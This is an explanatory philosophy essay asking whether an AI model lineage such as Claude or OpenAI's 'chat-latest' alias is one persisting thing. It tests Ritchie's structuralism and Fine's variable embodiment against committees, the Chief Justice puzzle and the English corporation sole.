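# AI model lineages as a single seat filled by successive checkpoints

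## What a model lineage is, and two theories of how groups outlast their members

AI developers often release successive language models under the same name. Anthropic has released many models as Claude since 2023, Google releases successive versions of Gemini Flash, and OpenAI has used many models in ChatGPT. People talk about each of these as one thing with a history, saying that it launched, got better at mathematics, or used to refuse more requests. A *model lineage* is the continuing thing, if there is one, that the successive models with a shared name are versions of.

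Most people would say that a court or committee can lose every original member and still be the same court or committee. Philosophers have long argued about such cases, which closely resemble a model lineage. Two of their theories, Katherine Ritchie's structuralism and Kit Fine's theory of variable embodiment, are precise enough to try out on AI models, though neither philosopher was writing about AI. Both theories come from metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what it takes for a thing to keep existing.

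### Checkpoints, names and releases

A language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little. A *checkpoint* is one fixed set of trained weights, so if the developer trains the network further, the result is a different checkpoint. One training run can produce a great many checkpoints, but the public sees very few of them.

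A *release* happens when the developer makes a checkpoint available to users through an app, a programming interface or a downloadable file. The developer often gives the checkpoint its own permanent name, usually with a date in it, and a checkpoint with such a name is called a *snapshot*. In 2024, for example, Anthropic released two checkpoints as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with full names ending in 20240620 and 20241022. A programmer who requests a snapshot by name gets the same weights every time, for as long as the developer serves them.

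An *alias* is a model name that the developer can point at one snapshot today and another next month. Software that uses the alias gets the new snapshot without any change to its own code. *Designation* is the developer's act of making a checkpoint the current bearer of a name. *Parallel deployment* means serving several versions from one lineage at once. *Retirement* is the formal withdrawal of a model from general service.

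Two things about this vocabulary could mislead. A user of a chat app meets more than a checkpoint. There are also hidden instructions from the developer, search tools, safety filters and so on, and all of these can change while the weights stay put. So "ChatGPT was odd this morning" may be true on a day when nobody touched the checkpoint. And the word "lineage" suggests ancestry, which the definition doesn't require. A developer might make a new checkpoint by training an old one further, or might start again from random numbers; either way it can go out under the old name. (New committee members don't descend from the old ones either.)

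The sentence "Claude has improved since last year" appears to describe one thing that was worse and is now better. A checkpoint's weights don't change, so if the sentence is literally true of a single thing, that thing is not a checkpoint.

The grammar is weak evidence, though. After an election, people in a town might say that the mayor has got younger, meaning that the new mayor is younger than the old one. "Claude has improved" could likewise mean that the checkpoint now called Claude is better than the one that had the name before. On that reading, the sentence is true whether or not there is a lineage. To choose between the readings, we need an account of when a thing survives the replacement of all its parts.

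### Structuralism: seats and the relations between them

On the strictest account, a group is nothing more than its members. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, gives the example of a philosophy journal whose editorial board replaces one retiring editor. The strict account implies that the journal now has a new board, though nearly everyone would count it as the same one. By the same reasoning, every new checkpoint would be a new thing. In subtler versions, some philosophers treat a group as a set or a series of momentary stages, which lets its membership change over time.

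Structuralists start from organization instead. On Ritchie's view, a group has a structure, which consists of positions and the relations between them. She calls the positions nodes, but this report calls them seats. In a baseball team, the seats include pitcher and catcher, and one of the relations is that the pitcher throws to the catcher. The group's members are whatever occupies the seats and stands in the right relations. An *occupant* can leave and another can take over, and the group continues. A group is one particular realization of its structure rather than the structure itself, since two baseball teams can share a structure without being the same team. The view also explains how the same five people can make up both a chess club and a nature club, because the relations between them differ in each.

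Most seats have only general requirements for who can fill them (a chess club's treasurer has to be a person, probably one who can do basic arithmetic), but Ritchie allows that a seat might admit only one individual. Lasagni uses this to account for the band Florence and the Machine, which has changed its musicians without much trouble but would arguably not survive the departure of its singer, Florence Welch. So a structuralist needn't treat all members as replaceable.

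Ritchie has given two answers to how much of a group's structure has to stay the same for the group to persist. In 2013 she wrote that "the persistence of G requires the continuity of the realization of S," where G is a group and S its structure. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, quotes that passage and thinks it is too strict. A company can survive absorbing other companies, shedding divisions and opening new departments, even when no reasonable description of its structure fits both before and after. A country can survive a revolution that replaces its whole system of government. Fine even imagines a society, The Inconstants, whose policy is to overhaul its structure every year, and which would cease to exist if it kept the same structure.

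By 2020 Ritchie had loosened the requirement to allow "groups to persist through changes … in structure," in a passage Fine quotes. Her later view also puts more weight on where structures come from. *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups* (Ritchie 2020) defines social structures as networks of relations that depend constitutively on social factors. Roughly, such a structure could not exist, or could not be defined, without things like rules, habits and agreements.

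The looser version is more plausible but harder to apply, because it needs a limit on how much a group's structure can change. Without one, a group could swap its structure for any other and still count as the same group. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, had already raised this problem for a criterion that Ritchie published in 2015. Under that criterion, two organized groups are identical if they have the same structure, with the same people in the same seats, at every time and in every possible situation. This doesn't specify which changes a group can survive, and Epstein points out that it is compatible with a group whose structure changes radically at every moment.

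Ritchie only hints at where the limit lies. As Lasagni reports these hints, a group's causal origin probably matters, and so might the intentions of its members or of "authoritative non-members," people outside the group with a say over it. The last hint is relevant to model lineages because a developer is not one of its own checkpoints. Lasagni proposes looking at the social factors that ground the group's structure. Suppose a prize committee switches from majority voting to unanimity. On Lasagni's account, the committee survives the switch if its charter permits either procedure, but if the charter forbids unanimity, the body that uses it is a different committee. If the charter doesn't address a change, such as electing a spokesperson, the group survives as long as nothing else that grounds it rules the change out.

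Charters are convenient because they are written down. Lasagni concedes that many of a group's grounds are unwritten beliefs and habits, and that it can be hard to say which ones count. A pop band's grounds, for example, might include its fans' feelings.

Structuralism may also not apply to model lineages, because it is a theory of social groups, and Lasagni notes that only individuals or groups occupy the seats in them. Epstein lists two further conditions that Ritchie put on organized groups in her earlier papers, that members choose to belong and that they have intentions in common. A checkpoint doesn't choose to belong to a lineage, and two checkpoints that served a year apart have no joint project in the way that committee members do. Taken literally, then, a model lineage is not an organized social group in Ritchie's sense. But the theory's pattern of persistence, in which a structure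 stays while its occupants change, might still apply to lineages.

### Rigid and variable embodiment

Fine's theory has a wider scope. He presented it in "Things and Their Parts" (1999) as an account of material objects in general, such as sandwiches, cars and rivers, and later applied it to groups, which he takes to be of the same general nature.

*A Different Kind of Whole* (Koslicki, 2008) presents the theory and the reasons for it. A ham sandwich doesn't exist until someone puts the ham between two slices of bread, even if all three pieces are already in the same kitchen, because the arrangement matters. Many philosophers had treated a whole as the plain sum of its parts, which gets the sandwich wrong because a plain sum exists as soon as any one of its parts does.

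Fine calls a whole a *rigid embodiment* if it is defined by both its parts and their arrangement. The notation is ⟨a, b, c/R⟩, where a, b and c are particular things and R is a relation. The whole exists at a time exactly when R holds of a, b and c at that time. ⟨a, b, c/R⟩ and ⟨a′, b′, c′/R′⟩ are the same rigid embodiment only if they have the same parts and the same relation. A rigid embodiment therefore can't swap a part, so replacing the ham in a sandwich makes a different sandwich.

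Cars do swap parts, which is why Fine needs a second kind of object. A *variable embodiment*, written /F/, has different *manifestations* at different times. F is its *principle*, a function that gives a manifestation for each time at which the object exists, and F(t) is the manifestation at time t. Fine lays down conditions for these objects, and the ones that matter here come to the following:

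- /F/ exists at t exactly when F(t) exists at t, that is, when it has a manifestation then.
- /F/ is wherever F(t) is, if F(t) has a location.
- F(t) is a part of /F/ at t, though perhaps not at other times.
- /F/ has at t the same *pro tem* properties as F(t). These are the properties that depend only on how a thing is at that moment, such as being red.
- /F/ and /G/ are the same variable embodiment exactly when F and G are the same principle.

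One of Fine's examples is the water in a river. The river contains a particular quantity of water at any moment, and an hour later other water has replaced much of it. Yet we say that the water is rising, even though no single quantity of water need be rising. Fine argues that "the water in the river" stands for a variable embodiment, and that the successive quantities of water are its manifestations.

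The theory would treat "Claude has improved" in much the same way. Suppose Claude is a variable embodiment, and last year's checkpoint scored 60% on a test while this year's scores 80%. How well a model would do on a test depends only on how it is at the time, so this looks like a pro tem property, and Claude would take each score from the checkpoint current at that time. Having improved depends on two times, so Claude can't simply take that property from the current checkpoint, which hasn't improved at all. The variable embodiment has improved because it had the lower score last year and has the higher one now. This gives the sentence a subject but doesn't show that it needs one, since the shorthand reading is still available.

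The condition about location matters less here. Copies of a checkpoint's weights can be in many data centers at once, and hardly anything people say about lineages depends on where they are. Fine later complicated that condition for groups. He thinks a college stays on its street when all its fellows go to Corsica, because only the building contributes to the college's location.

The condition about identity matters most, and it depends on what sort of thing a principle is. Koslicki reads it to mean that F and G are the same if they give the same manifestation at every time. Jacinto and Cotnoir (2019), in *Models for Hylomorphism*, point out that one could instead count two principles as different when they have different conceptual content, even if their values never differ. Suppose a developer keeps two aliases that point to the same checkpoint from the first release to the last. The aliases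 pick out one variable embodiment on Koslicki's reading, but they may pick out two on the other reading.

Baratella (2023), in *Towards an Understanding of the Principle of Variable Embodiments*, introduces the theory with a city's mayor, an office whose manifestation is Charles at one time and Tom at another. Baratella argues that a principle can't be a function in the usual mathematical sense, a set of pairs that matches each time with a thing. A complete list of past releases with their dates is such a set, but it doesn't determine which checkpoint will be the next Claude. If the principle of a lineage covers the future as well as the past, it has to involve some way of selecting checkpoints as well as a record of the results. Fine describes the principle only as a function and leaves its nature fairly open. Koslicki also complains that Fine sets almost no limit on which functions may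 serve, a complaint that matters most for a name its owner can apply to anything.

### One committee under both theories

Take a club with a three-person committee, which replaces one member a year.

| Year | Chair | Secretary | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| 2022 | Dev | Ben | Chloe |
| 2023 | Dev | Ella | Chloe |
| 2024 | Dev | Ella | Farid |

By 2024 none of the people from 2021 are left, but everyone in the club would still say it has had one committee all along.

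A structuralist describes the committee as having a structure of three related seats: the chair runs the meetings, the secretary keeps the minutes, and the treasurer reports the accounts to the chair. In 2021 Ana, Ben and Chloe stand in these relations. When Dev takes the chair, he takes on Ana's relations to Ben and Chloe. The same happens with Ella and then with Farid. At every stage three people realize the structure of this club's committee, so even the strict 2013 version counts it as the same committee in 2024 as in 2021. Ana in particular was not necessary, unless the seat somehow required her.

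Fine's theory involves more objects. Let R be the single relation that combines everything in the last paragraph. In 2021 there is a rigid embodiment ⟨Ana, Ben, Chloe/R⟩. When Ana steps down, R no longer holds of those three people, so that embodiment stops existing and ⟨Dev, Ben, Chloe/R⟩ begins. The table gives four different rigid embodiments. The committee is a fifth object, the variable embodiment /F/, where F gives, for each time, the rigid embodiment of the three people whom the club has by then elected to the three posts. Ana is a part of the committee in 2021 because she is a part of its manifestation in 2021. If most of the committee's members in 2023 are left-handed, the committee is mostly left-handed in 2023, whatever was true of it before.

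Oddly, a rigid embodiment can stop existing and later exist again, which will matter when a developer brings back a model it had withdrawn. If the club re-elected Ana, Ben and Chloe to their old posts in 2030, the committee would have existed the whole time, but ⟨Ana, Ben, Chloe/R⟩ would exist again after a gap of eight years, because it exists whenever R holds of those three.

So far the theories agree on everything a club member would care about, but they differ if the club changes the posts. Suppose that in 2023 it abolishes the post of treasurer and hands the accounts to the secretary. On Ritchie's 2013 version, the old structure is no longer realized, so the old group is gone and a two-person committee has taken its place. On her 2020 version, the committee may have survived, and Lasagni would read the club's rules to find out. On Fine's theory, the committee survives if its principle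 gives a two-person manifestation from 2023 on. But another function agrees with F until the treasurer goes and gives no manifestation afterwards, and it has its own variable embodiment. Fine's conditions imply that both objects exist, but they don't determine which one people meant by "the committee." To find that out, one would probably have to read the club's rules as well.

### Three tests

Human groups and model lineages differ in some obvious ways. We can identify these differences in every case with the same three tests: how many seats there are, whether there is exactly one manifestation at each time, and what selects that manifestation.

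The club's committee has three seats. A lineage such as Claude or Gemini Flash seems, at least at first, to have one, which successive checkpoints fill in turn. This matters a good deal for structuralism, because the relations between seats were most of what made the committee's structure the particular structure it is, and a structure with one seat has no such relations.

Fine draws structures as graphs, in which even a single seat can have its own label, such as the property of being male on the father's seat in a traditional family. The label on a lineage's seat might be "is a language model" or "is small and cheap to run", but these labels would fit the seats of several competing lineages equally well. Claude's seat differs from Gemini Flash's in its outward relations, meaning which company fills it, under which name, and which users and programs reach the model in it. Structuralists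 can include outward relations, since a pitcher's role includes throwing to the other team's batters as well as to the catcher. But a lineage has only one seat, so only outward relations can distinguish it from its competitors.

Fine's theory fits a single seat more easily, because the manifestation of a variable embodiment doesn't have to be a trio. It could be the checkpoint on its own, as a quantity of water manifests the water in the river, or a rigid embodiment with only one part, of the form a/P, where a is a thing and P a property. Jacinto and Cotnoir note that Fine earlier called such an object a qua-object. An example is a checkpoint *as* the current bearer of a name. A bare checkpoint exists before its release and can remain on a disk for years after its retirement, whereas the checkpoint as current bearer exists only while it bears the name.

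**Is there exactly one manifestation at each time?** The number of manifestations is separate from the number of seats. The committee has three occupants but one manifestation at a time, which is the three of them together in their posts. A function can't give two values for the same time, so if a lineage is a variable embodiment with one checkpoint as its manifestation, only one checkpoint can be the manifestation on any given day. Parallel deployment makes this doubtful. If a developer serves three versions under one family name, such as Claude or Gemini Flash, it isn't obvious which version is the lineage's manifestation, or whether that question has an answer. Fine does allow a seat in a structure to be empty or to hold several occupants at once, and Gemini Flash will be the test case for that idea.

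The club selected its manifestation by election. Other groups might use appointment, inheritance or an automatic rule. For a lineage, the natural candidate is designation by the developer, who usually built the occupant as well. Since the developer is outside the lineage, it would be an authoritative non-member in Ritchie's terms.

Human groups can also be controlled from outside. Fine discusses a university department whose bylaws end every committee after a year unless the department agrees to let it continue. The department agrees that *this very committee* will continue, so the grounds for the committee's continued existence refer to the committee itself. Similarly, a developer's announcement of a new version of Claude already mentions Claude. Fine suspects that this apparent circularity may be harmless in the social case, where the reference occurs only inside somebody's attitude, as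 part of what the department agrees to, and so may not require the committee to exist "out there" beforehand.

The department and the club may be poor guides to a developer in one respect, because their choices happen under rules that someone can appeal to. If the club's chair announced that the committee now consisted of three passers-by, the other members could point to the rules and correctly say that it did not. It is much less clear that any comparable rules exist when a company decides which checkpoint is Claude.

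## Human offices with one holder at a time: the Chief Justice and the corporation sole

Like a model lineage on this view, many human posts have a single seat that different people fill in turn. A city has one mayor, a parish has one rector, and the US Supreme Court has one Chief Justice. It is unclear whether theories of courts and committees apply to such posts. When John Roberts succeeded William Rehnquist in 2005, was there some further thing, the Chief Justice, that was first Rehnquist and then Roberts, or were there only two men who held the same job?

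### A puzzle about the Supreme Court, and its twin

In 2004 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano published a puzzle about what the Supreme Court is. López de Sa (2007) quotes it at length in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* and then raises the same puzzle about the Chief Justice.

One easy way to identify the Supreme Court with its nine Justices is to say that "the Supreme Court" refers, at any given time, to whoever the Justices are then. The Court can't be any particular set of people that includes Stephen Breyer, because it decided *Roe v. Wade* twenty-one years before President Clinton appointed him to it.

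Uzquiano argues against the repaired view. Suppose the Senate appoints all the Justices, and never anybody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. On the repaired view, the Court and the committee are both those nine people, so the Court is the committee. But the two bodies meet at different times, follow different rules, have different powers, and might even act against each other. If they were identical, whatever is true of one would be true of the other (Leibniz's law). Uzquiano concludes that the Court and the committee are *groups*, which have members but are not identical to them.

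López de Sa adds to the story that the committee's members elect the Chief Justice as their head. On a popular view, which Uzquiano also suggests, "the Chief Justice" simply refers to the person who has the job, so the Chief Justice and the committee's head are one person. Yet the Chief Justice and the head chair different sessions, under different rules and with different powers, and they too might act against each other. So if the original story shows that there is a Court over and above the Justices, the expanded one ought to show that there is a Chief Justice over and above Roberts. López de Sa calls such things "office" people, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Alan Sidelle. An office person would be a single thing composed of Rehnquist for some years and of Roberts afterwards.

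On the view in dispute, "the Supreme Court" and "the Chief Justice" work in the same way, each picking out whoever fits it at the time. One might object that "the Supreme Court" is a real name, whereas "the Chief Justice" is only a description, like "the tallest person in the room." López de Sa answers that this objection assumes the view is false instead of arguing against it.

López de Sa also matches Uzquiano's more detailed arguments one by one. Suppose the Court is in session and nobody has called a meeting of the committee. "The Court is in session" is true, and "the ethics committee is in session" seems false. But "the Chief Justice is chairing the session" is equally true, and "the committee's head is chairing the session" is equally odd. A defender of the repaired view might say that the nine are in session *as the Court* and not *as the committee*. Uzquiano replies that we would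 then have to accept that the ethics committee is in session as the Supreme Court, which sounds wrong. López de Sa finds one reading of that sentence acceptable, and thinks the matching sentence, in which the head chairs the session as the Chief Justice, is no better or worse.

The last argument takes more steps. Here it is beside its twin, in slightly shortened wording:

| Step | The Court and the committee | The Chief Justice and the head |
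|---|---|---|
| Premise | The committee is one of those the Senate assembled. | The committee's members elected the head. |
| Identity | The committee is the Supreme Court. | The head is the Chief Justice. |
| So | The Supreme Court is one of the committees the Senate assembled. | The committee's members elected the Chief Justice. |
| Premise | No committee the Senate assembled can interpret the Constitution. | Nobody the committee's members elected presides when the Senate tries a president. |
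| So | The Supreme Court can't interpret the Constitution. | The Chief Justice doesn't preside when the Senate tries a president. |

Both conclusions are false, so the argument in each column goes wrong somewhere. Uzquiano blames the identity, but in the right-hand column it is at least as natural to blame the second premise. The members did elect somebody who presides at those trials, namely Roberts, though they didn't elect him *to* preside at them. If that answer works on the right, it's hard to see why the same answer fails on the left. The Senate did assemble nine people who can interpret the Constitution, though it didn't give them that power by assembling them.

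López de Sa concludes only that if Uzquiano's puzzle establishes that there are groups, it also establishes that there are office people. This doesn't show that there are no groups. He suspects that the arguments for groups and for office people both fail, but he doesn't explain why.

### Accept office people, or do without groups?

One can accept both conclusions. Someone who believes in Fine's variable embodiments has little reason to accept courts but reject office persons, because an office person is just a variable embodiment whose manifestation at each time is a single holder. Fine welcomes a "rich abundance" in the ways objects can form wholes. Uzquiano's later view is more restrained. In *Groups* (Uzquiano 2018), he proposes that a group at a given time is nothing over and above some individuals as they meet a certain complex condition. On a one-person version of this view, the Chief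 Justice in 2006 would be nothing over and above Roberts as he meets the condition of holding that office.

*Social Mereology* (Hawley 2017) argues against both. For most of 2015, Boris Johnson was both Mayor of London and the Member of Parliament for Uxbridge and South Ruislip. Hawley finds it unattractive to say that the mayor and the MP were two material objects, each distinct from Johnson but located exactly where he was. There was one man with two roles, and it was sometimes hard to tell which role he was speaking in. Hawley warns that if we distinguish the mayor from the MP, we may soon have to distinguish a husband from a father, or a student from a volleyball player, when they are the same person. Hawley would also rather treat two boards with the same members as one material object with two roles.

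This is probably easier to accept for the mayor than for the boards. We may therefore be tempted to look for a difference that lets us treat the Court as something beyond its justices, but the Chief Justice as just Roberts.

### Do nine seats do anything that one cannot?

An office with one seat may differ from a group with several because it lacks relations among seats, which Ritchie and Fine both use to tell apart two groups with the same members. Nine people can be related to each other in many ways that aren't possible when there is only one person.

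The puzzle remains even if the patterns are the same. If the ethics committee copied the Court's procedures exactly, with the same chair, order of speaking and majority rule, the nine justices would stand in the same relations to each other in both bodies. Still, only the Court can interpret the Constitution, and only the committee answers to the Senate for its work on ethics. The two bodies differ in how they relate to everybody else, and a single seat has relations of that sort too. In Fine's notation, Roberts with the property of being Chief Justice is a different rigid embodiment from Roberts with the property of heading the committee.

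Relations among the Supreme Court's seats also help less than one might expect in telling them apart. *Does it Matter Whether John Roberts Becomes an Associate Justice* (Dorf, 2005) describes how President Bush, after Rehnquist's death, withdrew Roberts's nomination to the seat vacated by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and nominated him as Chief Justice instead. The Chief Justice's seat has duties of its own, but O'Connor's was one of eight seats for Associate Justices, each with one vote and much the same work. We know which of the eight it was because O'Connor had held it. So even on a court of nine, people identify most of the seats by their line of holders, as they would have to with a lineage that had only one seat.

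The Chief Justice's seat owes part of its character to the other eight, since there would be no sessions to chair without them. It also has duties outside the Court. According to Goldstein (2011), a law professor, most of what the Chief does in public either resembles the Associate Justices' work, concerns the administration of the federal courts, or seems ceremonial. A structuralist can therefore describe the office as one position in a larger structure, without supposing that it contains an office person. A parish rector, who has no colleagues of equal rank in the parish, is a closer match for a lineage.

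Having several members explains, for example, how a court can rule five to four without any single vote being the ruling. Fine points out that a company may declare bankruptcy through its chief financial officer, whose position in the structure explains why the act counts as the company's. In an office with one seat, only the holder's act could count. None of this shows that the Court is something over and above its members, because Hawley could reply that the nine justices made the ruling together.

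The clearest difference appears when a holder dies. Eight Justices remained after Rehnquist's death, and hardly anybody would say that the Court had stopped existing. But Ritchie's *What are groups?* (2013) seems to imply that it had, because on that account a group exists only while its structure is realized, which requires an occupant in every position. A structuralist can avoid this conclusion by including rules for carrying on with eight in the Court's structure. This won't work for an office with one holder, since a death leaves no one to carry on.

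Fine's conditions imply the same conclusion. If the Chief Justice is a variable embodiment whose manifestation is the current holder, it exists only while someone holds the office. It therefore didn't exist between Rehnquist's death and Roberts's swearing-in, when it had no manifestation, and it existed again once Roberts was sworn in. The seat, unlike the office person, existed even while it was empty, or Bush would have had nothing to nominate Roberts to.

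Wilhelm (2022), in *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, holds that a group is simply some things at a particular time. He is willing to accept empty groups, so a vacant office might count as one, but he also holds that groups at the same time are identical if they have the same members. If two parishes have no rector on the same day, they therefore share the same empty group, and we can't use that group to tell which parish has since found a new rector.

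The number of seats affects whether a thing can last through a gap between holders. But it is no reason to believe in the Court and not in office people, and a model lineage with one seat is no worse off than the Chief Justice.

### Names that refer to the current holder

On the deflationary view, there are only holders, and terms like "the Chief Justice" refer to different ones at different times. For groups, this is a minority position. Pagano (2023) reports that the vast majority of philosophers take a group to be one thing, while a few, including Uzquiano in his later work, take it to be many. Horden and López de Sa defended a version of the minority view in 2020. As Richardson (2022) explains it in *Social Groups Are Concrete Material Particulars*, "the Supreme Court" refers to several people at once, sometimes the current Justices and sometimes an earlier bench.

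On this shorthand reading, applied to models, the name in "Claude has improved" refers to whichever checkpoint has it at the time in question, not to a lineage.

This handles the analog of Uzquiano's puzzle well. Suppose Anthropic sold the current Claude checkpoint to schools under a second name, Tutor, and told Tutor's users that it would help only with homework. Only Claude would be for general use. Most people would still say that one model had two jobs, rather than that there were now two models in addition to the one set of weights.

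Anyone who holds this view still has to explain why the puzzling sentences sound as they do. Richardson considers three explanations and finds problems with each.

The first explanation is that the verb's meaning shifts with the role. The nine justices are in-session-as-the-Court but not in-session-as-the-committee, so we never say that they both have and lack the same property. Hawley finds this especially plausible for social roles because we already talk that way. Speaking as your colleague, I might tell you to work all weekend, but as your friend I might tell you to rest. Richardson objects that nearly every verb we apply to groups or people would then need a hidden role attached to it. The theory would also need to explain why "the ethics committee is in session as the Supreme Court" still sounds false.

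The second explanation is that the noun shifts between referring to the people and referring to their role. On this view, when we say that the Court can interpret the Constitution and the committee can't, we are comparing two roles. But a role at most involves the power to interpret the Constitution, which is different from having it. Richardson's best examples use the noun both ways in one sentence. One says that the Supreme Court has the power to interpret the Constitution and exercised it in the *Dred Scott* decision, but an abstract role didn't decide that case. In another, someone asks who has the power, and you point at the Justices and say "they do," though you can't point at a role. One could invent a special reading for each such sentence, but Richardson wants a general account of how the words combine.

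According to the third explanation, "the ethics committee is in session" is literally true but misleading, because it suggests that the nine are doing committee business. Richardson's counterexample to this is "the Supreme Court has more powers than the Special Committee." That sounds true, and nothing can have more powers than itself.

Richardson thinks that the Court and the committee are one material thing, so these objections are not a defense of office people. He offers a psychological explanation for our impression that they are two things. People associate different norms with the two names, and when the norms conflict, one set dominates our thinking. When the norms don't matter, the impression fades. If the Justices beat some members of Congress at football, we could say equally well that the Court won or that the committee won. Similarly, if the checkpoint in the earlier example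 solved a chess problem, we could credit Claude or Tutor without much caring which.

Sentences about "Claude" can mix holder and role in the way Richardson describes. For example, "Claude, which refused my question this morning, has been on the market since 2023" sounds normal, even though its two claims are true of different things. The current checkpoint refused the question, while the brand has been on the market since 2023.

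"The Supreme Court, which ruled against the company this morning, has met in Washington since 1801" is fine, but "The president, who gave a speech this morning, has lived in the White House since 1800" sounds as if it describes one very old president. On this test, "Claude" behaves more like the name of a court than the title of an office, even though it has one seat. López de Sa's parallel doesn't predict this contrast, because his examples concern two roles at the same time rather than one role at two times.

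The test is suggestive but can't settle much. "The local paper, which I've just spilled coffee on, has been going since 1850" also sounds natural, even though the coffee fell on a copy and it is the institution that dates from 1850. Fine draws a more general lesson from sentences like these: one thing can have some of its features through one part and some through another, as a house is red because its exterior is red. France has a temperate climate and is a charter member of the United Nations, but he sees no need to treat "France" as ambiguous between a region and a state. On that approach, Claude could have refused a question through its current checkpoint and have been on the market since 2023 through earlier ones.

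A deflationist can reply using Wilhelm's theory of *counterparts*. On this theory, the present Court exists only now, but it has counterparts at other times that make sentences about its past true. Similarly, "Claude has been on the market since 2023" could be true of today's checkpoint because it has had a counterpart on the market ever since then, without there being a lasting Claude. But the deflationist would need to explain why a 2023 checkpoint from Anthropic is a counterpart of today's Claude and a 2023 checkpoint from OpenAI isn't. The deflationist would presumably appeal to the name and who controls it, as a believer in lineages would.

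### The corporation sole

English law has a device that seems to treat an office as a legal person. A corporation is an artificial legal person that can, for example, own land and go to court. A *corporation aggregate*, such as a company or a town council, has many members, while a *corporation sole* has one at a time. The standard examples of a corporation sole are a bishop, a parish rector and the monarch. The historian F. W. Maitland studied its origins and explained in *The Corporation Sole* (Maitland 1900) why he thought it a failure.

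The trouble began with the glebe, a piece of land that a medieval rector, or parson, had the use of and that went to the next parson rather than to his heirs. It was very hard to say who owned it. The parson could do more with it than a tenant for life could, but less than an outright owner. The patron, who chose the parson, had once owned the church and its land but had gradually lost that ownership. In a 1430 case, the judges disagreed about whether the parson had full ownership or only a life interest, with the rest belonging to the patron. Chief Justice Babington said that when an abbot died, the property stayed with the house, which still had monks in it, but when a parson died, the church was empty.

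In the sixteenth century lawyers began to call the parson a corporation. Maitland cautiously traces the idea to Richard Broke, whose digest of the law came out in 1568, ten years after his death. Edward Coke later made "sole" and "aggregate" the two main classes of corporation. Chief Justice Fineux had already objected in 1522 that a corporation needed both a head and a body, and that one man could not be made into a corporation because he "is not a permanent thing and cannot have successors." Fineux was relying on the fact that a body of several people can stay in existence while it replaces one of them, the same difference that appeared when Rehnquist died.

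Succession is the part of the corporation sole that works best. Under section 180 of the Law of Property Act 1925, property that belongs to a corporation sole passes to each successor unless somebody has disposed of it. A bishop's official land therefore goes to the next bishop without a new gift or sale.

Vacancies were a harder problem. The fifteenth-century judge Thomas Littleton had said that full ownership of the glebe belonged to nobody and was "in abeyance." A continuing artificial person could have owned the land between one parson and the next, but Coke's corporation sole was a mortal man who filled an office, and when he died the freehold went into abeyance too. Maitland complains that the device failed at "just the first service" one would want from it. The 1925 Act deals with part of the problem by giving the next holder, on appointment, any interest in property that the office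 would have acquired while vacant.

Maitland's other test was whether the holder could deal with the office as a separate party. Eight men once sold a colliery to a company of which they were the only members, and the Court of Appeal treated it as a sale by eight persons to a ninth. But a parson can't lease land to himself, because he can't be both landlord and tenant. A bishop who holds land both officially and privately can't give it from one capacity to the other. Maitland could find no case in which a corporation sole had sued its holder or been sued by him.

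Modern company law suggests that a legal person can be separate from its member even when it has only one, if the law makes it so. In many countries, one person can now set up a company, be its only shareholder, and rent an office to it. English law had never quite separated the parson's corporation sole from the parson in this way.

The law had not decided whether a corporation sole was a "he" or an "it." When Parliament disestablished the Irish Church, it dissolved every ecclesiastical corporation in Ireland as of January 1, 1871. Maitland pointed out that this did not dissolve the clergy, so the statute treated the corporation as separate from the clergyman. But a statute on time limits for lawsuits treated them as the same, listing bishops and parsons themselves as corporations sole. A corporation sole normally couldn't own movable goods and probably couldn't make most kinds of contract.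 Maitland called it "either natural man or juristic abortion." He thought the law could manage without it, since executors and trustees also hold property for the benefit of others and nobody invents an artificial person for them.

Maitland cared about the corporation sole largely because of the Crown. In his introduction to the German jurist Otto von Gierke, included in *State, Trust and Corporation* (Maitland), he wonders why lawyers stopped treating the king as the head of a body of many people and classed him with the parish parson instead. *The Crown as Corporation* (Maitland 1901) describes what could happen when the law tied too much to one holder. The king's peace once died with the king, and people robbed each other freely until there was a new king.

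The legal history gives some support to the deflationary reading. A series of ordinary people, with rules about what passes from each to the next, could have achieved most of what the corporation sole did. The corporation sole is therefore weak evidence for office people, even though it is the most official-looking example of one. The history doesn't prove that there are no office people, because a legal person and a metaphysical object are different things, and a chess club can exist without being a legal person.

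Unlike the parson's office, a model lineage isn't a legal person, even a defective one. It also has no equivalent of the glebe, the land attached to the parson's church, because the developer owns the weights, the servers, and usually the name. The parson had duties toward later parsons. Coke treated him as something like an owner when that helped his successors, and as a tenant for life when he tried to do anything that would harm them. A checkpoint has no duties to its successor. If Anthropic withdrew every Claude model for a month, no property would be left without an owner, and a customer with a year's contract would still know whom to sue.

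## OpenAI's "chat-latest": a fixed name for a changing model

OpenAI publishes a rule for which model gets one of its names, much as the law set out who would get the parson's land next. Programmers who use OpenAI's models in their own software specify a model by name in each request they send through the company's programming interface, or API. If they specify "chat-latest", OpenAI's servers pass the request to whichever model the company has most recently assigned to that name.

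OpenAI had offered similar aliases before, such as chatgpt-4o-latest and, in early 2026, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. The version numbers in those names limited which models the aliases could sensibly point to. The name chat-latest, which dates from May 2026, has no version number.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI promises on its developer page, *Chat Latest*, to update the model behind the chat-latest alias regularly, but it sets no schedule. The company suggests using the alias to try the newest chat improvements and recommends other models for production, meaning software that customers depend on.

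OpenAI doesn't state the reason, but it's easy to infer. The only version that the same page lets programmers lock in is chat-latest itself, so a programmer who likes the current model can't keep it. On May 28, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's standard fast model, to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A program that turned each bullet point into a shopping-list item might have stopped working properly that day, though nobody had changed its code.

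A fixed name only partly protects customers from changes to a model. In September OpenAI repaired a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, without renaming either model, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

### The alias as a function

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has a dated entry for each change to chat-latest. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise are paid ChatGPT plans. The labels in the last column are invented, because OpenAI gives none of these models a fixed name in the API.

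| From (2026) | What chat-latest points to | Recommended for production | F(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | s₁ (unnamed) |
| May 28 | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | s₂ (unnamed) |
| June 24 | Latest Instant model in ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | s₃ (unnamed) |
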